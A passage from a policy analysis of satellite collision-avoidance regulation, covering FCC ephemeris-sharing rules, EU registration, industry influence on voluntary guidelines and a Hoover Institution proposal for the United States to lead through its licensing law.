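An operator that dislikes a strict regulator can look for a more lenient one, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. Regulators usually respond by controlling access to the market. The FCC's ephemeris and contact duties, like its five-year disposal rule, also apply to foreign operators who want to serve US customers. The FCC has also largely stopped foreign satellites from reaching the US market through a ground station's licence, so their operators will generally need their own authorisation. The EU's registration would have a similar effect.

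This works for companies that need American or European customers. It does little about a constellation that serves only its home market, whose satellites may still cross the same orbits. States also compete for operators, and the FCC says the United States must be "the best place for the space industry to build, operate, and license". The FCC is the regulator best placed to impose a stop requirement, but this competition gives it a reason not to go first.

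Government satellites are the other gap. The FCC does not license satellites owned by the Defense Department, although companies that sell services to the military need an FCC licence (Breaking Defense, *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining*, 2026). In Europe there is still a dispute over how to treat dual-use satellites, which serve both civil and military users. Kubilius wants identical technical duties for them because they create the same collision risk.

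Critics can also object that voluntary texts come from the firms they would bind. AIAA's guide comes from four constellation operators, and the law firm WBK describes it as a supplement to the FCC's debris rules. The FCC has sided with operators on some points but not others. It adopted the collision-avoidance contact, which several operators wanted, and dropped the 48-hour update, which operators opposed. It also rejected the more detailed reports that NASA had proposed. But it recommended its eight-hour interval for all satellites below 2,000 kilometres, which was stricter than the limits suggested by SpaceX (750 kilometres) and NASA (500 kilometres).

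Public comment at least makes such influence visible, and operators know things that officials do not. An independent check on compliance would be a better safeguard than keeping companies out of the drafting. The EU is moving away from independent checks in one respect, because the Council has dropped the requirement that the national technical bodies involved in certification be public. Some could therefore depend on fees from the operators they assess, as ship classification societies do.

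### Leading through US law

In a 2026 Hoover Institution paper, *Space Safety and Sustainability, Part II*, D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues argue that the United States should not wait for international agreement. They estimate that US-based entities operate about 75 per cent of active satellites. They want US licences to require a "safety bundle" of data by default, and regulators to turn industry best practices into binding rules. They expect other countries would then adopt the same formats to get better data. Their model is satellite navigation, where no single body governs the American, European, Chinese and Russian systems, but shared formats let them work together.

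The best evidence for this approach is its speed. The FCC went from proposal to adopted rules in nine months, while the UN's sustainability guidelines took nine years. The FCC's order also includes much of the bundle that D'Amico and colleagues published a month earlier, namely ephemerides, margins of error, planned manoeuvres and contacts. Their bundle also includes the spacecraft's size and whether it can manoeuvre. Automatic systems need the size to calculate the probability of collision.

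The 75 per cent figure overstates the leverage, because most of those satellites are Starlinks and SpaceX already shares its paths and reports on its manoeuvres. The operators who share least are mainly Chinese and Russian, and US licences apply to them only if they want American customers. The navigation analogy is also weaker than it looks, because makers of navigation receivers gain directly from compatible data, whereas a satellite operator that reports a failed burn mostly helps others. Rival governments may also hesitate to copy a system whose first recipient is the US Space Force. D'Amico and colleagues warn against tying the shared system to a single operator's platform, and a foreign government could object to relying on a single country's platform for the same reason.

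D'Amico and colleagues propose making best practices binding, but attribute them to the "AIAA Space Safety Coalition". The AIAA and the Space Safety Coalition are separate groups with different texts, so a regulator would have to pick one. D'Amico and colleagues also want more autonomous manoeuvre planning but, like both texts, leave out emergency stops.

They ask Congress to decide which agency should be in charge, with the FCC as one near-term option. A decision by Congress would also settle the objection of the House Science Committee, which has questioned the FCC's authority over debris. The FCC is asking whether operators should share ephemerides more often than every eight hours and what else the safety reports should contain. Comments are due 30 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register. Commenters could propose a one-hour deadline for confirming autonomous burns in answer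 to the first question and a count of emergency stops in answer to the second.
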